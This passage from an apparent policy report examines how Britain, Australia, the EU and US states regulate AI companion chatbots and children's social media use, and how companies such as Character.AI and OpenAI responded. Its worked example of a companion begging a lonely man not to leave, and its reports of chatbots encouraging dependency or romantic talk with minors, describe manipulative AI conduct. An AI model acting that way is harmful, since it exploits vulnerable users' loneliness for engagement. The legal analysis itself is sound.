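Ministers justified these plans with a public consultation that ran from 2 March to 26 May. They received 116,211 responses, including more than 54,000 from parents and 14,000 from children. In the parents' questionnaire, 95% of respondents wanted restrictions on what chatbots can do, as did 74% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who replied. In the full-length version, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, and 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds agreed.

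These percentages describe the people who chose to reply. Parents who worry about the internet are more likely to fill in a government questionnaire than parents who do not, and charities and MPs encouraged their own networks to take part. A larger response does not correct for this, because 100,000 volunteers can be as unrepresentative as 1,000. Some of the young respondents were also adults, since the group included people up to age 21.

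The government knew about the problem and commissioned a separate survey of a nationally representative panel. But it counted its representative polls in the headline total of 116,211, which therefore mixes two very different kinds of evidence. Kendall then wrote in the foreword that nine out of ten parents wanted social media banned for under-16s, although the finding applied only to parents who responded.

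The answers are still useful for comparing groups. Only 19% of the children and young people who replied supported a minimum age of 16 for all social media, but most wanted limits on chatbots, so they were not just agreeing with every restriction in the questionnaire. Support for chatbot limits therefore seems broader than support for the social media ban, at least among people interested enough to answer.

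### What has become law in Britain

Britain has changed government since July. Andy Burnham is now prime minister, and Lisa Nandy's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has taken over online safety. Its *Fact sheet* (2026), updated in September, still had sections on chatbots and mandatory breaks, so the chatbot plans survived the change on paper.

The first regulations came in December and concern only social media. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Childhood first* (2026), a press release of 7 December, announced a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts from 26 May 2027. It also promised further regulations by May on subjects other than chatbots: livestreaming, contact with strangers, overnight curfews for 16- and 17-year-olds, and ways around the account ban.

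British law now gives the government powers over chatbots, but no regulations appear to have closed the loophole, barred children from sexual chatbots or required breaks. The government said in July that it would introduce further regulations within a year. The legal deadline in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act seems to apply only to the first regulations, so the social media rules would meet it. If so, the chatbot measures depend on the new ministers keeping their predecessors' promise.

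### How the social media age limit spread

Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media was the first of its kind, and other governments took it up quickly.

| Date | Place | Step |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Australia | Parliament passes the minimum age |
| November 2025 | Denmark, Malaysia | Governments announce plans for minimum ages of 15 and 16 |
| December 2025 | Australia | The minimum age takes effect |
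| February 2026 | Spain | Government announces a minimum age of 16 |
| March 2026 | Australia | eSafety publishes an update on compliance |
| 15 June 2026 | Britain | Government announces a minimum age of 16 |
| 7 December 2026 | Britain | Government announces the regulations |
| 26 May 2027 | Britain | The minimum age is due to take effect |

Britain is an unusually clear case of borrowing because its officials said they were following Australia. In the June statement, they promised to "use the same model as Australia" and reprinted eSafety's criteria for deciding which platforms count. They repeated the promise in the September fact sheet. Kendall's department also reported that it had worked closely with its Australian counterparts to learn from their experience.

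The details of the two bans are also similar. Australia's covers platforms on which people interact and post, if the platform has a recommendation algorithm, an endless feed, a feedback feature or content that expires. Britain's covers platforms on which people see each other's posts, if the platform has an infinite feed or uses persuasive features such as likes, disappearing stories or recommendation algorithms. The disappearing stories are the best evidence of borrowing because a drafter had no need to single them out, as with the three-hour reminder in the American laws. Nine of the ten platforms that eSafety considered covered are also among the eleven that the British government expects its ban to cover. The exception is Kick, a streaming site. The British list also includes Discord and Pinterest.

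British ministers changed how the ban is enforced. In Australia, companies assess for themselves whether the ban applies to them and notify eSafety, whereas in Britain Ofcom will publish a list of the platforms covered. Platforms there will have to use "highly effective" age checks, and Ofcom will be able to fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Under Britain's version, a platform can also avoid the ban by replacing its infinite feed with a simple one and dropping any other features that trigger it, according to Self (2026), *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*. The Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, call this a loophole. It could equally be the most useful part of the rule, because it gives companies a reason to remove the features that worried ministers.

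### Adoption before evidence

Denmark and Malaysia announced their plans before Australia's ban took effect, so they could not have known whether it would work. Spain acted about two months after it took effect. Britain waited six months, long enough to see some results, which were discouraging.

The June statement reported concerns that industry compliance "remains low". Citing eSafety's March update, it said that many Australian children who already had accounts had kept them, and that others were getting around the restrictions. Some platforms' age checks had been easy to bypass. British ministers concluded that they needed stronger checks rather than a delay.

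The British government learned how a ban can fail in practice and adjusted its own, but it did not learn whether a ban makes children healthier or happier, because nobody had shown that yet. Low compliance makes this harder to find out. If most of the children in a study keep their accounts and the study finds no benefit, researchers cannot tell whether the policy was bad or companies ignored it.

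The domestic evidence was also limited. The department acknowledged that heavy social media use is associated with poor mental health, but that researchers do not know whether one causes the other. Its academic panel took the preliminary view that the harms are small on average across all young people but serious for some.

The government also ran a four-week pilot with about 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17. Some had a limit of 15 minutes a day on each app, some had an overnight curfew, some lost their social media apps altogether, and a control group changed nothing. Families reported better sleep and concentration, although some teenagers felt cut off from their friends. But the participants knew which group they were in and were reporting on themselves, and the pilot was too short to show much about mental health. The government published the results on 14 July, a month after it had announced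 the ban. Better evidence should come from studies of tens of thousands of British teenagers, which the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, will fund once the ban is in place.

Britain seems mostly to have imitated Australia. A respected government had acted, the problem felt urgent, and a finished model was available. Domestic pressure also played a part, since the consultation gave ministers a good idea of how many parents would approve, even though its respondents were not a representative sample. Prestige seems to have encouraged both imitation and competition. British ministers copied Australia's model while claiming to go "further than any other country", competing for a reputation as the leader on child safety rather than for trade or investment.

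### Why the age limit stopped short of chatbots

Neither Australia nor Britain has extended its social media ban to AI companions, partly because of how the bans define social media. Australia's ban covers services whose purpose is social interaction between two or more users, and Britain's covers services that show users other people's posts. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time fits neither definition, so each government would have needed a new rule to cover it.

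British ministers also faced less public resistance than their caution suggests. Over 90% of the parents who responded, and 66% of the children, supported a minimum age for chatbots. The government had justified its social media ban mainly by citing a similar majority of parents. For chatbots, ministers gave more weight to the benefits that respondents described, chiefly finding information and help with learning, and left general assistants open to all ages. The consultation therefore supported ministers' choices but did not determine them.

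A blanket age limit would also be a cruder tool for chatbots than for social media, because a 14-year-old who could still message her friends without Instagram would lose a maths tutor without ChatGPT. Ambrose made the broader argument in August that American lawmakers err by "simply transplanting" age verification and blanket bans from social media to chatbots, and doubts that these measures worked well on social media.

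Chaney's campaign in Australia shows that a government can reject a rule borrowed from abroad and still respond to the concern behind it. The age limit proposed in June would have been simple to state and would have shut children out of every chatbot it covered. The clause the government accepted in October lets children use chatbots and makes companies responsible for how the chatbots behave towards them. Companies, eSafety and eventually the courts will have to work out when a friendly chatbot has become a substitute for human friends.

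## The European Union's general rules on manipulation

The European Union has no law in force written for companion chatbots, although governments around the world copied its data protection law, the GDPR. In May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) reviewed the subject for the European Parliament's research service and found only general laws that may cover companions: the AI Act, the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the GDPR. In September the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the first EU rules on companions as part of a child safety bill called the KIDS Act. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

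The gap is partly due to timing. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most people had used a chatbot for anything except customer service, and lawmakers finished it in 2024. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) points out that the Act's ban on manipulation was not designed for people who form relationships with software. EU laws also take years to pass, whereas California enacted two chatbot laws in eleven months. Member states have limited room to act alone, because the AI Act is meant to stop them from restricting AI systems unless it expressly allows them to. A French or Dutch version of California's SB 243 could therefore face a legal challenge.

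### Two bans in the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices throughout the EU, and two of the bans could apply to AI companions. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, both apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour and significant harm is reasonably likely. Unlike the American chatbot laws, the bans apply to any AI system, so a regulator does not first have to decide whether ChatGPT is a companion.

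The Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. They cover psychological and financial harm as well as physical harm, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, and regulators should consider how severe the harm is and how it accumulates. One example, listed by DLA Piper (2025), is a chatbot that impersonates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice, leading to scams and significant harm. Because it involves fraud, that case is much easier than one where a companion makes users dependent without deceiving them about its identity.

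BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. Its *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) concludes that Article 5 is of limited use against companions, because it is unclear which practices the article covers and because the "significant harm" requirement often excludes psychological harm. Under the guidelines, significant harm can include psychological harm. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and psychological harm is hard to prove and to trace to one product, so the requirement may still often exclude it in practice.

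National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, so a companion app company with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €1.4 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as "highly fragmented and decentralized". The best-known European cases against companion apps, including Italy's against Replika, have relied on data protection law rather than these bans.

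### A companion that pleads with the user to stay

Suppose a 40-year-old man who lives alone has talked to an AI companion every evening for six months. When he says good night, it replies that it will be lonely and begs him not to go, and he usually stays for another hour. Some Replika users have described similar appeals.

The plea is not subliminal, since he can read it. It is more plausibly manipulative, but the law requires it to be "purposefully" manipulative. If the company wrote the plea into the character's instructions, or kept it because tests showed that it lengthened conversations, a regulator would have good evidence of purpose. If the model picked up such pleas from romantic fiction in its training data, the company could argue that nobody intended it. The regulator could also call the plea deceptive, because it expresses loneliness that the company could not show to be real.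 The company would answer that the man knows he is talking to software.

The plea to stay must also appreciably impair the man's ability to make an informed decision, and lead him to a decision he would not otherwise have made. Staying for an hour after saying good night looks like such a decision. Intent matters less here, because an effect on behaviour is enough. But human friends also persuade people to stay longer than they meant to, and one man's account would prove little. Comparing conversations with and without the plea would give far better evidence, and usually only the company has the data to do that.

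The case would probably fail on the question of harm. One late night is not significant harm, but six months of lost sleep and neglected friendships might be, because cumulative effects count under the guidelines. The regulator could act before any harm occurred, since harm only has to be reasonably likely. But it would have to show that the pleas were likely to cause the harm, which would be hard because the man was lonely before he downloaded the app.

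Article 5's vulnerability ban would help a lonely man even less. Its list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness, which is hard to call a "specific social situation" because almost anyone can be lonely. The ban would be easier to apply if he were 14, or had depression serious enough to count as a disability. The regulator would then not have to prove that the companion used a manipulative technique, but would still have to prove that it distorted his behaviour and was likely to cause harm.

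### The duty to disclose, and the dates

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. They must do so by the first interaction but, unlike companies in New York, do not have to repeat the notice. The man in the example has known since the first evening that his companion is artificial, so Article 50 would not help him. It is more useful when a user could mistake the AI for a person, as with a character that claims to be a licensed psychiatrist.

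The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed several deadlines, mainly for high-risk systems. It did not postpone the chatbot notice, according to the law firm COBALT, but it gave companies with older systems until December to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The amendment also added two bans to Article 5, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes that the new bans have a separate starting date and that the dates for the older bans are unchanged. The business federation FEDIL lists the fines for breaches of Article 50.

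| Rule | Applies from | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Notice that the user is talking to AI (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content (Article 50) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | €15 million or 3% |
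| Bans on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |

### What platform and consumer law reach

The DSA could deal with compulsive use more directly, but it was written for online platforms. Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use, except the smallest, to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. In its 2025 guidelines on that article, the European Commission warned that the growing number of chatbots and companions inside platforms could worsen existing risks to minors and create new ones. The guidelines cover a companion such as My AI because Snapchat is a platform. An app in which one person talks to one chatbot may not be covered at all. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) places such chatbots in a "regulatory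 grey zone".

The Commission has preliminarily found that TikTok broke the DSA through addictive design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The Commission has also opened proceedings against Snapchat over the protection of minors. An AI companion that messages a child to bring them back to the app would raise a similar concern, but the Commission could use the same reasoning only if the companion were part of a platform.

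The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids companies to mislead or pressure consumers. Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, it does not require significant harm, but it does require a link to a commercial decision. A companion that begged a user not to cancel a subscription would fit the directive well, while one that begged a user on a free plan to keep talking would be a more doubtful case. The consumer group BEUC considers the directive promising but thinks that it, the GDPR and Article 5 are all of limited practical use against designs that cause dependency.

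### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace that directive, according to its *Making your online experience fairer* (2026). The proposal followed a 2024 review, which found that consumer law had only partly achieved its aims online. Consumer groups wanted stricter rules, while TikTok and other platforms saw little need for them, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act*.

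The proposed Digital Fairness Act would turn the directive into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty duties for digital services. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or run an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. This ban would cover standalone companion apps, which the DSA may not. An annex would list designs that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. It is unclear whether a chatbot's words count as part of its interface, but if they do, the Commission could one day add the pleading goodbye to the list. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that how well the proposal would protect consumers in relation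 to AI agents remains to be considered.

The act would also broaden the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include someone affected by a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair their judgment. A recently widowed user of a companion app might qualify, though Article 5 of the AI Act would probably not protect them because of their bereavement.

Several other provisions would affect companion apps without singling them out. Companies could not target advertising using profiles that contain sensitive data, such as information about health or sex life, and people tell companions a great deal about both. They also could not target ads at someone they know "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor. Apps that children use would have to switch off virtual currencies for them unless a parent agreed, which could affect apps that sell gifts for a character. But companies would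 not have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, so a company that does not know its users' ages would avoid some of these rules. The Commission left age checks to the KIDS Act.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for violations across much of the EU. The rules would apply a year after the act came into force, so companies would have to comply from late 2029 if Parliament and the member states took two years to agree. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) lists social media, video platforms, shops, streaming, booking sites and games as the services covered, but does not mention chatbots. The Commission's rules for chatbots are in the bill it proposed two months earlier.

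### From a minimum age to the KIDS Act

In October 2025, the European Parliament's consumer protection committee voted by 32 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions, unless parents agreed to earlier use. According to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, the committee also wanted the Commission to enforce the AI Act against manipulative and deceptive chatbots. The full Parliament adopted its resolution in November, but it was not binding, and only the Commission could propose a law based on it. In its reply, the European Commission (2026) pointed to its DSA guidelines, which include safeguards for some AI features, and to a review of those guidelines due in 2026.

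The Commission then came close to proposing an age limit for chatbots. In July 2026 an expert report for its president, Ursula von der Leyen, suggested a "social media plus" approach that could include AI companions, according to Brandstätter's *Broad range of digital services to face EU under-13 access curbs* (2026). Two days before the bill's launch on 17 September, TechSpot's *The European Union wants to ban chatbots and online games for kids* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the draft would restrict chatbots for under-15s. The bill lets children open their own social media accounts at 15 and have limited, parent-supervised accounts at 13 and 14, but it sets no minimum age for chatbots.

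Instead, Article 14 regulates how companions and general chatbots behave towards minors:

- Companies must avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- By default, a chatbot may not use what a minor told it in earlier conversations, except where necessary for safety.
- Companies must assess the risks before release. All but the smallest must keep monitoring them afterwards.
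- Chatbots inside social networks, video platforms or games may not start automatically, and it must be easy for minors to opt out.
- Parents must have tools to enable and control the access of children under 13.

These protections would apply unless the company has established that a user is over 18, so an adult whose age it has not checked would get the child's version, much as under California's Adam's Law. A senior EU official said that chatbot providers would have to use some form of age assurance, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). Fines would reach 6% of turnover, according to Stanciuc's *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s* (2026), and the authorities that enforce the AI Act would supervise chatbot companies.

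The new test is much easier to meet than Article 5's, since a regulator would not have to prove distorted behaviour or significant harm. If the man in the example were 14, the nightly pleading would probably meet it. Other cases would be harder to judge. Roeingh describes a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but weeks of them may lead the child to rely on the companion. A company would have to predict this before release, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Roeingh also notes that Article 14 does not expressly cover how companies train their models, although training is one reason chatbots are so agreeable.

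The choice to rely on parents has also drawn criticism. A YouGov survey of 970 French children aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents found that 16% of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions, even though most such services do not admit children under 13. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to guide their children's use of AI. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, asks why the Commission would bar a 12-year-old from a social media account but let the same child use an AI companion under parental control. The survey does not show whether social media or companions are riskier. Half of regular companion users reported negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all teenagers surveyed, but unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

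### National rules and the single market

The Commission also had a commercial reason to act. France wanted a social media age limit of 15 while the expert panel favoured 13, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday*. Spain and Denmark have their own plans, so a company might have to check for a different age in each country. In its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, the European Commission says that a single age would replace differing national rules and give companies legal certainty.

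That single age applies to social media, so it might not settle national differences over AI. Italy passed an AI law in September 2025 that requires children under 14 to have a parent's consent to use AI systems. A 13-year-old in Milan therefore needs permission to use a chatbot, while one in Vienna does not. Only a few countries have gone this far, and the KIDS Act could set a common standard before many more do. But the Act still needs the support of Parliament and the member states, as Smalley (2026) stresses in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, and Parliament has already voted for a stricter rule on companions.

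### Has anyone copied the EU's wording?

The chatbot rules in China, Australia, Britain and the American states do not use Article 5's test. China's ban on emotional manipulation comes closest, and its drafters knew of the AI Act. But the ban does not require significant harm, and the idea that a company should not distort people's decisions was common in consumer law long before the AI Act, so the resemblance is weak evidence of copying.

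The EU's influence is more likely to appear in general AI laws than in laws on AI companions. For example, the AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 would ban systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in ways that harm them. Lawmakers writing rules for companions had little reason to borrow from Article 5. They wanted to stop particular behaviour quickly, but Article 5 sets a general test with several elements to prove, and no well-known companion case had shown that it worked.

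The KIDS Act resembles foreign chatbot laws more closely than the AI Act does. China banned inducing emotional dependence five months before the Commission proposed a rule on dependency, and California adopted its limit on chatbot memory for children a week before the Commission proposed nearly the same limit. The memory rule is stronger evidence of borrowing, because limiting memory is an unusual way to protect children. It is not proof, since both bills had been in preparation for months and the GDPR's data minimisation rule could have led the Commission to the same idea independently.

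## How chatbot companies respond to differing rules

A company that offers a chatbot in many countries has four main ways to handle differing rules. It can follow the strictest rule everywhere, make a separate version for each country, make a separate version for children, or withdraw from a market. Its choice determines whether a law in California or Australia affects users elsewhere. The largest companies have mostly split their products by age and used the same split in many countries, while smaller ones have changed their products for a single market or left it.

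### What each choice costs

Two of Bradford's five conditions for a Brussels effect, regulatory capacity and political will, mostly determine whether a company responds to a rule at all, because ignoring it is cheaper than any of the four choices. Market size then matters most in whether the company complies or leaves. If it stays, the cost of making separate versions of the product for different markets determines how far the change spreads.

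| Choice | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One strict version everywhere | The change is cheap and costs little revenue, or is hard to confine to one place | Nomi's new safety instructions |
| A version for each country | The market is worth keeping and the change would lose customers elsewhere | Chai's end to free access in Australia |
| A version for each age group | Several large markets have strict rules for children, and adults want more freedom | ChatGPT for Teens |
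| Withdrawal | The market is small, or the rule costs more than the customers bring in | Chub AI in Australia |

Companies can easily offer different versions of a chatbot in different countries, because they can usually tell a user's country from their internet address. Varying a chatbot by age is much harder, because the company has to ask for, estimate or verify each user's age, and every method puts off some users or gets some ages wrong. Once a company has built an age system for one country, it can use the system in others at little extra cost. Rules about children should therefore spread further through companies than rules that only require a feature to be switched off in one place.

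Bradford's condition that consumers cannot move away also holds less well for chatbots than it first seems, because a user in Sydney can use a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in Singapore.

### Character.AI excludes children from open-ended chat

Character.AI first tried to keep its teenage users by adding safeguards, but later excluded them. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors on the day Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024. By the summer of 2025 it had a separate version for under-18s, with stricter filters, fewer characters and a notice after an hour's use, but it relied on users to report their own ages.

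On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day and planned to reduce the limit gradually (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Under-18s could still use Stories, in which the user chooses how a plot develops.

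| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues, and Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors |
| 13 October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs California's SB 243 |
| 16 October 2025 | eSafety, the Australian regulator, sends its notices |
| 28 October 2025 | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announce a federal bill |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
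| 24 November 2025 | The change begins in the United States |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 243's main duties begin |
| Early 2026 | The change reaches Australia |

The first lawsuit came a year before the announcement, while the Californian law and the Australian notices came within three days of each other. MinterEllison dates the notices to 23 October, but Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Character Technologies (character.ai) compliance* (2026) gives 16 October, as eSafety does. Either way, Character.AI had less than two weeks to react to them before its announcement. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* also reports that the company made the change in the United States first. That order is hard to explain if Australia was the main cause.

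No law in force required the change either, since SB 243 had not taken effect and does not bar children from chatbots. The company's statement cited news reports and questions from regulators, and Nolan notes that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company and six others at the time. The statement did not mention the lawsuits against the company, but they may still have been a cause, since a company has good reason not to say so while it is defending them. The change most likely came from a year of pressure from courts, reporters and investigators, mostly in the United States.

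Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing the company, called the change a "good first step" but objected that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or how suddenly losing a companion would affect children who depended on one. The features that create dependence would remain for adults.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" without saying how much each contributed. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They are right that a company's policy does not bind its next owner. In California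 and New York, however, an owner that readmitted children would have to meet much stricter laws that take effect in 2027.

### Three smaller companies in Australia

Chub AI, the company that withdrew from Australia, seems to have left before it received a formal notice. eSafety's press release places the withdrawal after the notices of 16 October 2025, but eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* dates the geoblock to 1 October. eSafety may have contacted the company earlier, or the company may have been reacting to Australia's older rules on unlawful material.

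Chub AI first tried a partial block. It told eSafety that from July it hid all sexually explicit companions from Australian users. Australians who searched for some companions saw a message saying that the law restricted the content and suggesting a way around the restriction: "Please use a VPN".

Chub AI probably lost little by leaving Australia. About eight of the 1,950 children in eSafety's survey (0.4%) had ever used it. Adults presumably brought in most of its money, but it was a small company and Australia is a modest market. Character.AI had more to lose, since 5% of the children had used it. It also had 37 people working on safety.

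Chai changed its service for one country, Australia. It told eSafety that it no longer offered free access there from 8 March 2026, the day before the new codes took effect. Requiring a subscription keeps out some children who cannot pay, but it is a poor age check because a teenager with a bank card can still sign up. Chai also loses free users this way, which may be why its statement to eSafety mentioned only Australia.

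Nomi, which had seven employees, promised further age checks. It also added a hidden instruction to every companion's settings, telling it to reject child sexual abuse material and encouragement of self-harm. Nomi did not describe the instruction as an Australian measure, and it would have had little reason to confine it to one country, because hardly any paying customer would leave over it and maintaining two sets of instructions would be more work than maintaining one. If the instruction applied everywhere, users outside Australia gained some protection because of a regulator that has no authority over the service they receive.

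### OpenAI and Meta build versions for teenagers

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building a system to predict users' ages. It said it might also ask for ID "in some cases or countries", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*. OpenAI began rolling out the system on 20 January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 and, if it probably does, applies extra protections.

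Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reports a global launch, with the European Union to follow some weeks later. The delay may be because predicting someone's age means drawing inferences from personal data, which the GDPR regulates. Reuters also reports that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content on ChatGPT. A company that can tell teenagers from adults can sell adults things it could not safely offer to everyone, so it has a commercial reason to build an age system even where no law requires one.

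Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can prove their age with a selfie through Persona, an identity verification company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that in Italy Persona may ask for both a selfie and a government ID. OpenAI therefore has one system with local settings, which are stricter in Italy, where the data protection authority fined the company over ChatGPT, although a court has since annulled the fine.

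Local law may force further changes to this system. Persona takes up to seven days to delete the selfie or ID, while New York's new law generally requires immediate deletion. California's rules could be a bigger problem because predicting age from account data is not on Eichen and Leong's list of the methods that the state's draft regulations allow when a device sends no age signal. The listed methods are facial analysis, government ID, and cryptographic techniques that confirm whether someone is a minor without revealing anything else.

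On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which applies automatically to users who give an age from 13 to 17 and to those it estimates to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*). It avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). California adopted similar rules three weeks later, and New York followed in October. OpenAI may have been preparing for those bills, which were already public, or responding to lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. Either way, teenagers in countries with no chatbot law could get some of the same protections.

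OpenAI's ChatGPT still treats users as adults unless they say they are minors or the system estimates that they are, whereas California's law and the EU's proposed KIDS Act make the child's version the default. Applying that default worldwide would inconvenience many adults, so it may well be limited to places that require it.

In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents stop their children talking to AI characters on Facebook, Instagram and the Meta AI app, block particular characters and see summaries of the topics discussed. Nolan reports that Meta planned to introduce the controls in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia early in 2026. Differences in law do not fully explain the choice of countries, because Canada had no companion chatbot law at the time. All four are large English-speaking markets, and it is easier to launch a new feature in one language.

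Meta announced the controls after Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed its chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples in the guidelines were inaccurate and that it had removed them. As with Character.AI, bad publicity seems to have prompted the company to act before any chatbot statute did.

American lawsuits also push companies towards a single national version. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 shared lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. Private plaintiffs brought five more suits the same week. A company can switch on a reminder only for users in Oregon, but it gains much less by making ChatGPT safer only in Kansas, because other states also have consumer protection laws and could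 bring the same complaint.

### App stores as checkpoints

Regulators can also place duties on companies that sit between a chatbot and its users, such as app stores. This is useful when the chatbot's maker is small, anonymous or abroad. Apple and Google run the main app stores outside China, so a regulator has only two large companies to deal with. China, Australia and California each place different duties on app stores.

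| Place | What the store or operating system does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| China | Checks that a companion app has completed its filings and safety assessment before listing it | The age of the person downloading it |
| Australia | Checks the ages of people who download apps rated 18+, if its risk assessment requires this | Apps with a lower rating, and websites |
| California | Sends each app the user's age range | Websites, and wrong ages entered on the device |

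China's approach suits a system in which companies already have to file paperwork with the government. An app store can refuse an app that has no filing, and regulators can have an app removed later, as officials in Hangzhou did with EchoMe. But a complete filing does not show how a chatbot behaves once people use it.

eSafety found that Apple's age checks before 2026 worked only if a parent had turned on parental controls. Apple announced stricter checks for adult apps in Australia in February, a month before the new codes began and seven months before the deadline for app stores to complete their risk assessments. The change covered Australia's own R18+ rating, so it was a local measure. The Australian codes also bind search engines, which gives eSafety another way to act against chatbots that people reach through a browser.

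California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account. Eichen and Leong explain that the system then places the user in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An app's developer must request the user's age group when the user downloads and opens the app, and the law treats the developer as knowing it. This closes much of the loophole in laws that protect minors only when a company *knows* they are minors.

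If Apple and Google also send the signal from devices outside California, chatbot companies would find it hard to argue in other states that they had no reason to know a user was 14. The two companies could instead restrict it to Californian accounts, as Apple restricted its new checks to Australia. For now, the decision is up to Apple and Google, and it matters to states whose laws depend on what a company knows.

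### How children get past the checks

Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warns that Character.AI asked users only for a date of birth, so they could easily lie about their age. The guide is undated, but it describes the service when the company was still working on the under-18 ban. The Italian authority found a similar weakness in Replika after two years of supervision.

In eSafety's survey, 5% of Australian children aged 10 to 17 had used an AI app meant for adults, and 2% had used a companion app meant for adults. The 2% is about 39 children in the sample, or roughly 50,000 nationally. Only 8% had used any companion, so about a quarter of that group had used an adult one. The question covered all past use, so much of this may have happened before the codes took effect, and the survey cannot show whether the codes have helped. Some children may also have been reluctant to admit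 using these apps.

Age checks that do not depend on a date of birth are harder to fool, but they fail in other ways. A child can borrow a parent's tablet, which will identify the user as an adult. A system that predicts age can detect a child who lied at sign-up, but it also makes mistakes. An adult mistaken for a teenager will probably complain and upload a selfie to prove their age, while a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to report the error. A company that counts complaints will therefore hear mostly about adults mistaken for teenagers, and may loosen the system in response.

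Excluding children from one service can also send them to a worse one, as happened when smaller developers advertised to Character.AI's former teenage users. Withdrawing from a country has a similar problem. Chub AI's geoblock blocks Australian children who don't have a VPN, but those who use one reach a service that has stopped adapting to Australian law.

### Whether the chatbots behave as companies promise

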